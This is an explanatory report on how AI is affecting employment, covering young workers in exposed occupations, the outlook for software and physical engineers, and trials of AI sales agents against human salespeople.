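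Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, because people with office jobs could work at home while restaurants and hotels closed. By November 2022 the difference had returned to its old level. If the decline had only reversed the pandemic gain, it would have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, and the difference is now about 17 points below that level. But employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT, and some of the causes of that earlier decline may still be having an effect.

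Offshoring is difficult to test because the payroll records don't show whether a firm hired someone abroad. Work that people can do from home is easier to move to another country, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Even among these, young workers did worse in the occupations more exposed to AI. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of the decline in jobs such as software development.

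Remote work could also hurt young people without any offshoring, since beginners are harder to train when they work from home. Using professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that the link between AI and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the payroll records, the link to AI became stronger and the link to remote work weakened, which they attribute to differences between the data sets. The results may also differ because one team defined junior workers by age and the other by a seniority label.

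Differences in education are the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. The gap halves among occupations with similar shares of graduates, and in the sample of firms followed since 2021 it falls to 6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to their education. But AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

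The payroll records can't show which explanation is right. But the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and a problem confined to graduates wouldn't explain the gap there.

Data on how people use AI provides more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to sort occupations by how much of their Claude use is automation and how much is augmentation. Young people's employment fell where automation was common, but showed no similar pattern where augmentation was common. Among workers over 40, employment growth was slightly higher in occupations with more augmentation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, though that could partly reflect those states' mix of industries.

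AI therefore probably accounts for part of the gap in office-based industries, but nobody can yet say how much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't regard any single study, including their own, as definitive. DG Trésor also concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

### Why the young might be hit first

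One explanation is that AI can supply much of what beginners know. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, the kind that can be taught from a textbook, such as the rules for depreciating an asset. Language models can learn this too, because they learn from text. Graduates have less tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is hiding a problem.

To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an AI model read 7,514 job descriptions and score each job from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds after adjusting for education, so the codified knowledge score may mostly reflect whether a job needs a degree.

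A different explanation is a general slowdown in hiring, which will reduce the number of young workers first, whatever its cause. Suppose a firm employs 40 accountants aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten of them turn 26, so the firm must hire ten more young accountants to keep the number at 40. If it hires only five, the group shrinks by an eighth in a year, even if nobody quits. The firm needs to hire far fewer accountants in their forties, because colleagues who turn 40 join that group as others turn 50.

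Hiring has slowed generally. In Canada, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the hiring rate in the three months to November 2025 was 22% below its 2017–2019 average, while the layoff rate was 9% below its own. Occupations exposed to AI may be especially vulnerable to a hiring slowdown because more of them require a degree, so a larger share of their workers start at 22 or later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where this difference in starting age matters less. They also find that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than the age group's ordinary turnover would explain. This suggests that the slowdown doesn't fully explain the gap, though it probably makes any effect of AI look larger among the young than among other workers.

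Both explanations could be true. A firm that expects AI to take over routine work can choose not to replace people who leave, which costs less than making staff redundant and avoids bad publicity. An Irish government report, covered in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, also finds that firms have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people.

### What company announcements can show

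Some executives say AI is a reason they are cutting jobs or hiring less. Gizmodo reports that the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because the firm now has AI. The chief executives of the online-shop platform Shopify and the language-learning app Duolingo have told staff to try AI before asking for a new colleague. Cloudflare and ClickUp gave AI as a reason for their job cuts in 2026, while Monday.com, which makes project-management software, denied that it was replacing people with AI.

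A firm's statement that AI did or did not cause its layoffs doesn't show what the firm would have done without the technology. Suppose a software company loses customers, gives its support staff an AI tool, and then lays off 50 of them. It might have laid off 30 without the tool. An honest chief executive could attribute the layoffs to AI or to falling sales, and may not know which mattered more.

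Executives also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may like to hear that AI has made a firm efficient, while employees and customers may prefer to hear that it has replaced nobody. DG Trésor notes that the first layoffs attributed to AI are concentrated in finance and computing, the industries most exposed to it. That is what one would expect if AI had caused them, but DG Trésor adds that firms sometimes use AI as a pretext for cuts with other causes.

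Layoff announcements are more useful for showing which functions a firm thinks it can do without. Researchers can then check whether the firm later advertises for the same work. If the jobs reappear in a country with lower wages, the cause was probably offshoring. If the firm serves as many customers a year later without refilling the jobs, AI becomes a more plausible explanation, though the firm may simply have employed too many people.

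Surveys include firms that don't make the news. *AI on the Horizon*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49, reports that almost 90% of firms that have adopted AI saw no change in employment, but that employers are more likely to cut junior roles because of AI. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 firms that the Banque de France, the French central bank, ran in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

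These firms may be wrong about the future, but they have less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive explaining a round of layoffs. Their answers also fit the payroll evidence better than layoff announcements do. Most of the change so far has come from firms leaving jobs unfilled, which they rarely announce.

### Building, selling and managing

If engineers, salespeople and owners were the last to be replaced, employment in building, selling and managing should already be holding up better than in other work that AI can do. The payroll study doesn't give separate figures for the three roles, but it lists the occupations in each exposure group.

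| Exposure | Building | Selling | Managing | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fifth | Software developers, mechanical engineers | Wholesale sales representatives, telemarketers | Chief executives, IT managers | Accountants, receptionists |
| Fourth | Civil engineers | Technical sales representatives, estate agents | Sales managers, operations managers | Lawyers, graphic designers |
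| Third | Engineering technicians | Shop assistants | Managers of social services | Nurses, schoolteachers |
| Second | None among the largest occupations | Cashiers, product demonstrators | None among the largest occupations | Electricians, cooks |
| Lowest | None among the largest occupations | None among the largest occupations | None among the largest occupations | Plumbers, cleaners |

Most engineers and managers, and many salespeople, are in the two groups where young people's employment fell by 11%. The groups where it grew by 10% include nurses, teachers, electricians and plumbers. So the occupations doing best for people starting out are mostly ones the three-role claim leaves out. But even in the most exposed fifth, about 30% of occupations employed more young people in 2026 than in 2022, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

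The evidence is clearest for people who build software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young people has fallen substantially in some occupations, including software development. In Canada, employment in coding-intensive occupations grew among people aged 30 to 49 and stagnated among those under 30, according to redim.ca's *Studying computer science in Canada*. Experienced engineers seem safe for now, but there could be fewer of them later if fewer beginners find work today.

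Experienced engineers are doing well, but this isn't good evidence that engineering is special, because customer service shows the same pattern and few people list it among the jobs that will survive AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older customer service representatives stayed stable or grew while employment of the youngest fell. So far, age has been a better predictor of falling employment than whether someone is an engineer, salesperson or owner.

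For selling and managing, the best available clue is whether AI mostly automates the work or helps with it (augmentation). In Anthropic's data from March 2025, wholesale sales representatives were among the examples of high augmentation. In later data, sales managers were among the examples of high automation, alongside customer service representatives and accountants. Selling is therefore not clearly safer. Chief executives were among the examples of high augmentation in both periods, so top-level management looks safer.

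These categories are not very stable, so an occupation's category is a weak basis for predicting its future. Supervisors of office staff were an example of high automation in the 2025 data but of high augmentation in the later data, perhaps because people had found new uses for the tools.

Payroll records give the least information about owners. They include a chief executive who draws a salary, but not a shareholder who lives on dividends or a sole trader who has no payroll. Applications to start businesses in the United States are well above their pre-pandemic level, and some of the young people missing from established firms may be working at new ones that the study doesn't cover.

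## Will engineers remain?

Software engineers still have plenty of work, even though AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their number is still growing in the United States, though probably more slowly than it would have without AI, and beginners are finding it much harder to get started. Whether software engineers remain in the long run depends on whether AI learns to decide what software should do and to check that it works. Civil, mechanical and electrical engineering differs because physical tests are slow and the law requires a licensed person to approve some of the work.

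### Deciding, checking and understanding

One argument that software engineers will remain is that writing code was never most of their job. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They started with surveys of how developers spend their time. A 2019 paper summarising these surveys found that coding took between 9% and 61% of it, depending on the study. Meetings and debugging took up much of the rest, but that doesn't explain why AI couldn't take those over too. So Narayanan and Kapoor used what engineers had written and told them about their work to identify the parts that the engineers thought would resist automation.

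They identified three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and deeply understanding the code, the business and the setting in which people will use the software. The first two require the third. Suppose a hospital wants a program that texts patients about their appointments. An engineer has to find out whether a text may name the clinic, since a relative might read it. Once AI has written the program, the engineer has to make sure that it doesn't text people who have cancelled, which is hard without knowing how the booking system records cancellations.

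Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has shortened only the middle step, execution. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In it, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

Both figures could be true if coding is a small enough share of an engineer's work. If that share is *c* and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 1 − *c* + *c*/8 of the time it used to. Output rises by 30% if *c* is about 26%, which is well within the range in the 2019 paper. Even instant coding would then raise output by only 36%. But it would raise output by about 156% for an engineer who spends 61% of the time coding, so the argument is much weaker for that engineer. The calculation also assumes that eight times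 as many lines means eight times as much useful code, which is doubtful because AI can write more lines than a task needs.

The list of bottlenecks is less reliable than the GitHub figures because it is based on what engineers say makes them hard to replace, and they have an interest in seeming so. They could also describe only what the AI they had used so far could not do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI won't remove the outer layers. When AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so a firm's advantage comes from the harder decisions that people still make. This is a good reason to expect some human decisions to remain valuable, but it doesn't show how many engineers a firm needs to make them.

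### From building to evaluating

A month later, Narayanan extended the argument to other jobs in a keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that firms can't automate much work with agents that are capable but unreliable. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A firm could safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second kind did.

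Most benchmarks don't distinguish between these agents, so Narayanan's team measured reliability separately. They tested whether an agent gives consistent results, still works despite small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible ones. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

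Narayanan expects people to spend less time building things and more time evaluating them. He compares this with the change from rowing boats to modern ships, where engines do the physical work and the crew decides where to go and controls the ship. A similar change has already happened in software. For more than twenty years, US statistics have counted programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software engineers, who also decide what to build and take charge of delivering it. The number of programming jobs has fallen, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs.

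The ship is a good analogy for how the work might change, but it leaves open how many people will do it. A large ship needs far fewer people per tonne of cargo than a fleet of rowing boats. Narayanan also compares future workers to crane operators, but cranes and shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand. His answer is that demand for software has no visible limit. He says employment in software has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since the days of machine code, even as each new generation of tools made programmers far more productive.

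He also limits the forecast in time. He thinks reliability, regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems will slow automation for a couple of decades, and that no laboratory breakthrough will put everyone out of work at once. After that, he hopes people using AI will still outperform AI working alone, but he concedes that this may become impossible in the distant future.

### How much of the coding can AI do?

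One reason to doubt that engineers will remain is that AI is better at software than at almost any other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted November study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI also writes much of the code at some companies outside the AI industry. In April 2026, Snap's chief executive said AI generated 65% of the company's new code.

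The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to jobs, since it could reach 100% with every engineer still employed. The share of that code that is good enough to use is more informative. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to measure this. More than 20 open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, wrote tasks based on those projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, they also defined what makes a change "mergeable", including its correctness, tests and style, and whether it stays within the scope of the request.

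Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the instructions less complete. For example, the instructions might describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough engineer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

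The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of Fable's changes that maintainers would accept. A change scores zero if it fails the blocking criteria, which cover essential requirements. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets. Since no change can score more than 100%, at least 49% of Fable's attempts must have passed the blocking criteria, though some of them probably had smaller faults.

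Cognition doesn't give a human score, but professional engineers would probably also fall well short of 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers found problems that the original didn't address.

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can finish alone with a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a person would need, which METR measures or estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026, when the longest horizon for software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, the longest horizon was already about 12 hours.

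In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

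The trend is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

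Equal multiples of time don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Firms also can't leave an AI with a long horizon unsupervised, because it fails half the tasks of that length and somebody has to identify the failures.

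AI can also beat experts at solving a problem once somebody has defined it. For FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, researchers took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. They gave AI agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28. This is strong evidence that AI can do difficult technical design in addition to routine coding. But human researchers had already chosen each problem and a way to measure success.

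### Is AI learning to specify and check?

Specifying and checking are partly automated. FrontierCode measures how well AI infers what an engineer has left unsaid, which is part of specifying. When maintainers write down what they expect, AI companies can train models to meet those expectations, so a skill can become easier to automate once someone finds a way to grade it. AI also helps with checking. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode, an AI agent found a security flaw in code that a project had accepted.

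Engineers disagree about how far this will go. Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI coding, finds that AI helps him decide and verify too, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the solution. Laurie Voss, whom Willison quotes, takes a more radical view and thinks the cost of reviewing, fixing and operating software is collapsing just as the cost of writing it did. Voss expects the whole job to become finding out what people want, defining it precisely and making the software pleasant to use. Engineers would then still have jobs, but their work would be closer to what product managers and designers do now.

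AI progresses fastest where a computer can check the answer. Willison cites the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who argues that finding flaws in software suits AI very well because an attack either works or it doesn't. METR's new open-ended tasks lack such a test, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good judgement is hard to test, it is also hard to train, so AI may learn it more slowly. But AI may still learn it, and engineers would be taking a risk by relying on a weakness that laboratories are trying hard to fix.

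For now, engineers reject a lot of what AI produces. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, in which developers kept only 44% of the agents' code in their saved changes. SWE-chat also distinguishes engineers who supervise agents from people who accept AI code without reading it (vibe coding). Vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers volunteered to log their conversations, so these rates may not hold for other developers.

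Even if AI checked code perfectly, a firm might still want a person to answer for it. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison also quotes, expects firms to employ some people as "meat shields", who take the blame for the AI systems they supervise. But someone who only took the blame, without checking the code, could in principle sign off on far more software than anyone can review today, and wouldn't have to be an engineer.

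So software work could grow while engineers lose it to other professions. A lawyer who knows what a contract tool should do could have AI build it. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical because people made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and a lack of skilled judgement kept non-engineers out more than the difficulty of the code did. However, none of those languages could ask a lawyer what the tool was for, write it, and test it. Clara Shih forecasts the reverse, that engineers will take over legal work, which assumes that engineers can learn law more easily than lawyers can learn to supervise software. Neither side has much evidence yet.

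### Does AI make developers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran the first careful trial of whether AI tools make software developers faster. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The result is now out of date, because the tools were much weaker then and agents that work alone for hours were still rare.

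METR (2026) reports on the follow-up study, which began in August 2025 and used the same design. It covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
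| Change in time per task with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so the results, taken at face value, don't establish that AI helped. But METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take them 20. So the tasks on which AI saves the most time were the most likely to be missing.

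Some developers also did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. The tools in the second trial date from late 2025, and the time horizon has grown roughly eightfold since January 2026, so neither trial is a good guide to how much AI speeds up engineers today.

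Data on whole teams suggest that when coding gets faster, problems arise in other parts of the work. Philipp Dubach reports that Google's DORA research programme links AI use to more frequent software delivery but also to more instability. He argues that teams would gain more from tools that help overloaded reviewers than from tools that produce more code.

### The job market for software engineers

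Economists at the US Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. AI as Normal Technology calls this the best estimate for the occupation. After three years, that gap leaves about 8% fewer engineers than there would otherwise have been. The estimate excludes self-employed people, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses. It also uses a broad definition of the occupation that covers many jobs besides coding.

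The growth can be consistent with the recent fall in US computer programming employment if software companies are shrinking while other firms hire. That fall is in one industry, and most software engineers work in-house at firms in other industries, such as banks and carmakers.

Layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on engineers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and attributed the cuts to AI, but it had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor found similar circumstances behind every AI-related software layoff they examined. In New York, employers must now state whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only the coffee maker Nespresso had said that it did, and Nespresso accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. But employers may be under-reporting automation's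 role. Fortune (2026) reports that the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes media and telecoms as well as software, doubled in a year to 2.4%. The job site Indeed attributes the rise partly to AI.

Job advertisements show a much bigger change in who gets hired. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports Indeed's figures for the US occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs fell from 29% to 10%, while the share for senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. If the total number of advertisements had stayed the same, the number for entry-level jobs would have fallen by about two-thirds. Total advertisements for software developers have fallen steeply since 2022, so the decline in entry-level ones is probably larger. This fits the payroll records, in which employment has fallen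 among young software developers but not older ones.

Advertised pay rose by about 46% in the most exposed occupations over the same period, compared with 25% in the least exposed. Some of this reflects a change in the mix of jobs, because average pay rises when employers stop advertising junior ones. Since ChatGPT's release, exposed jobs have gained a pay premium of about 5.7%, which shrinks to 2.4% among jobs of similar seniority. Advertised pay for senior jobs still rose faster in exposed occupations, by 45% compared with 28% elsewhere.

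These are offers to new hires. In another Indeed survey, covered in People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth*, more than half of employees in AI-exposed roles said their earnings had stagnated or fallen in the past year. A senior engineer may therefore need to change jobs to benefit.

### Where would senior engineers come from?

Engineers learn to judge code by writing a lot of it and dealing with their mistakes. Osmani (2026), who spent over 14 years at Google, writes in *The Agent-Era Career* that he developed his judgement by writing boilerplate and fixing bugs, which agents now do. He worries less about AI writing bad code than about engineers losing the ability to notice it. Firms are cutting the jobs in which people learn to check code, which may be the work that remains for engineers.

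The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose 100 people become engineers every year, each works for 40 years, and it takes ten years to become senior. There are then 1,000 juniors and 3,000 seniors. If the intake falls by two-thirds, the number of seniors doesn't change for ten years, because everyone who becomes senior in that time has already started work. After that, the number of seniors falls by about 67 a year. Firms that respond by hiring more beginners must wait another ten years for them to become senior.

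Individual firms have little reason to prevent this. A firm that trains a beginner pays for the supervision and the mistakes, and a competitor can then hire the trained engineer. Duprey reports that Indeed's chief executive calls the result a "vicious cycle", in which employers bid up the pay of senior engineers while refusing to train the juniors who could become senior. Internships for American students were also scarce in summer 2026, partly because teams had less time to coach interns.

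The shortage might never arrive. If AI can review code as well as a senior engineer within ten years, firms will need fewer seniors, and cutting junior jobs will have done them little harm. Beginners might also learn faster with AI as a tutor. Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses, says his latest course is on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. He suspects that some people are already learning from chatbots instead, and that others doubt there will be developer jobs to train for.

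Cloudflare is the best-known firm to move the other way. In 2025 it announced that it would hire as many as 1,111 interns in 2026. *Help build the future*, by Russell, Knecht and Cheong, presented this as an investment in the people who would build its future technology. Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026) reports that more than 750 "early-career builders" had shipped products across 48 teams by October 2026. This is well below the 1,111 interns Matthew Prince wrote about in May, but the year wasn't over and some interns may not have shipped anything.

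Even 750 interns is a lot for Cloudflare, which had just cut its staff to roughly 4,000. Hiring them shows that a firm can give beginners useful work alongside AI. But interns are cheap and temporary, so the better test is how many of them Cloudflare still employs in a few years. It may also find the programme hard to justify if other companies hire away the engineers it trains.

### Civil, mechanical and electrical engineers

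Mechanical and civil engineers score almost as high as software developers for exposure to AI, which can do much of their calculation and reporting. But the rest of their work is harder to automate.

The main difference between software and physical engineering is testing. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again hundreds of times in an hour. A new gearbox may need months on a test rig, and engineers can't test a bridge design by loading the finished bridge until it collapses. AI can run the computer simulations engineers use, but these are only as accurate as their data about the soil, the steel and how people will use the structure. Slow tests also make it harder to train AI for this work, because much of its progress in coding came from a method that depends on quick, automatic checks.

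Some engineering work also happens on site. A civil engineer may inspect the ground, find that the drawings of the old drains are wrong, and work out a change with the contractor. An electrical engineer commissioning a substation has to measure what the installers actually connected. AI can advise on this work from photographs and sensor readings, but for now somebody has to be there.

Finally, the law often requires a human engineer. American states generally require a licensed professional engineer to take responsibility for the design of public works and many buildings. This requirement protects civil engineers most. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so a mechanical engineer at a carmaker may have no more legal protection than a programmer. Licensing also keeps a training route in place, because a licence usually requires a degree, two exams and about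 four years of supervised experience, but it doesn't oblige any firm to hire trainees.

Physical engineers are worse off than software engineers in one respect. Cheaper coding makes software much cheaper, but cheaper design hardly changes the price of a bridge, which is mostly materials and construction. If design is a tenth of the cost and AI halves the work it takes, the bridge becomes 5% cheaper. Even if customers respond by buying 8% more bridges, the total design work falls by 46%. Engineers who mainly produce drawings and calculations in an office could therefore lose a lot of work, while those who spend their time on sites and tests are safer.

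There is little direct evidence of how these engineers are doing. An Indeed analysis covered by HR Dive found that advertised pay for hourly jobs was falling in both industrial engineering and software development. But it was also falling in marketing and sales, and most engineers earn a salary, so this is weak evidence about AI's effect.

### In which sense will engineers remain?

Experienced software engineers currently remain in all three senses, since the occupation exists, employs many people and pays well. There is good evidence that it will continue to exist for the next several years, because AI still makes too many mistakes for firms to stop checking its work. The evidence that it will keep employing many people is weaker. Employment could keep growing if demand for software keeps rising faster than output per engineer, but the three-point slowdown happened with tools much weaker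 than today's. High pay for senior engineers may last longer than high employment, particularly if firms keep training too few replacements.

For people starting out in software, only the first sense is well supported. Entry-level jobs still exist, but there are far fewer of them, and the high advertised salaries are mostly for people with experience that beginners can't easily get.

Civil engineering has the best case for remaining, since ending it would require changes in the law as well as better AI. Mechanical and electrical engineers have less legal protection, but slow tests and on-site work still make them harder to replace. Physical engineering may still employ fewer people than it does now, and there isn't enough evidence to say whether it will pay better or worse.

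## Will salespeople remain?

Some salespeople will probably remain for a long time, mainly those who handle large, complicated sales and those who serve customers in shops. Jobs selling by chat or telephone are much less secure. In a 2026 trial, an openly labelled AI agent made sales as often as human chat staff, at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

### The tasks and the jobs

Suppose a company makes blood analysers for hospitals. Its sales representative has to find hospitals with ageing machines, get a laboratory manager to take a call, and explain what the new machine can and can't do. The representative then negotiates the price and service agreement, gets a signature to close the sale, and keeps the account by coming back when something breaks or the contract is due for renewal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wholesale and Manufacturing Sales Representatives* lists much the same duties,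 plus tasks such as analysing sales figures and filing expenses.

Few sales jobs include all of these tasks. A shop assistant rarely looks for customers or negotiates, and mostly answers questions, takes payment and restocks shelves. Someone who sells credit cards by telephone makes first contact and closes the sale in the same call, then may never speak to the customer again. An account manager for large contracts may spend years working with a handful of customers.

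Firms already split some sales between people. A representative who doesn't know a product well often brings a technical expert to the presentation, then takes over to get the buyer's agreement. In terms of Garicano's theory of bundles, finding prospects is probably easy to separate from the rest of the job, but negotiating and keeping the account are harder because both depend on what the customer said last time.

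| Occupation | US jobs | Projected change over ten years | Median pay per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop assistants, including parts salespeople | 4,271,400 (2025) | −5,700 | $35,560 |
| Cashiers | 3,157,200 (2024) | About −313,000 | About $33,000 |
| Representatives for non-technical products | 1,310,500 (2024) | +4,400 | $66,780 |
| Representatives for technical and scientific products | 303,200 (2024) | +5,700 | $100,070 |
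| Sales managers | Roughly 700,000 (2025) | +29,000 | $148,270 |

The figures for shop assistants come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Sales Workers*, and those for cashiers from Wagedex's *Cashiers*, which republishes official data. The number of sales managers is an estimate based on the 4% growth the Bureau projects for them.

Cashiers account for all of the decline in sales jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected for 2024 to 2034. Cashier jobs would fall by about 313,000, while other sales occupations together would gain about 15,000. The bureau's newer *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts a 1.4% fall in sales jobs from 2025 to 2035 and attributes it to e-commerce and AI tools. However, BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology progresses much faster than in the past.

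The table has no row for telephone selling because official statistics split it across several occupations. They group representatives who phone customers from an office with those who travel to see them. Telemarketers are a separate occupation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recognizing sales workers on Salesperson Day* (2025) gives their pay as $36,340, about the same as shop assistants' pay.

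### What might a buyer want from a person?

The career guide Vault makes the common argument that computers are unlikely to replace the personal relationships salespeople build, and adds that mail-order catalogues didn't eliminate sales workers. But catalogues couldn't answer questions or negotiate, so they are a poor comparison for AI. A better argument would have to identify what buyers get from a person that AI can't give them.

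Salespeople might remain because buyers need someone they can trust. A laboratory manager can't try an analyser for five years before buying it, so has to rely on what the seller says about breakdowns. A representative who hopes to sell to the same hospital again has a reason to be honest. Trust would keep salespeople employed only if buyers still doubted AI after it had built up a good record, and if reviews and money-back guarantees were poor substitutes for a person's word.

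Buyers may also want someone to blame. If the product fails, the buyer can call the salesperson, who knows whom to contact at the factory and could lose the next commission. An AI agent has no commission to lose, but the firm that runs it must still honour the contract. The need for accountability would therefore preserve sales jobs only if buyers want a particular person to answer for the sale. Even then, one person could answer for sales made by many AI agents.

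Finally, a visit shows that the seller has spent time on the buyer. Suppose a visit costs $500 and one in ten leads to a sale. Visits are then worth making only if a sale brings in more than $5,000 in profit, so the hospital learns that the seller takes it seriously as a customer. At the same success rate, an AI message that costs 6 cents is worth sending for a profit of 60 cents, so the hospital learns almost nothing from receiving one. Better AI can't change this, because the signal depends on the seller's time being scarce. But the signal matters only if buyers can recognise it and care about it. A seller could also show commitment in another way, such as lending the hospital a machine for a month.

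### Trials of AI sellers

The best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), is now old. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they learned this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

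Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence hadn't changed. This supports the claim that buyers prefer people, but also shows that they can do so even when people don't provide better service. The calls were highly structured, so skilled workers had little chance to show skills beyond the script.

Later trials used generative AI, which can answer questions that nobody scripted. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied 44,614 shoppers who contacted a large online retailer with questions in September and October 2023. Those who got an AI chatbot spent 16.3% more than those who got an automatic notice that no help was available. The retailer had reserved its few human agents for problems after the sale, so the chatbot did work that had mostly gone undone.

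In further experiments, the chatbot did about as well as human staff, but a chatbot with a person who could take over if needed did best. Sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone, although the second result is only weakly significant. AI was much weaker in 2023 than it is today, so it probably needed a person's help more often.

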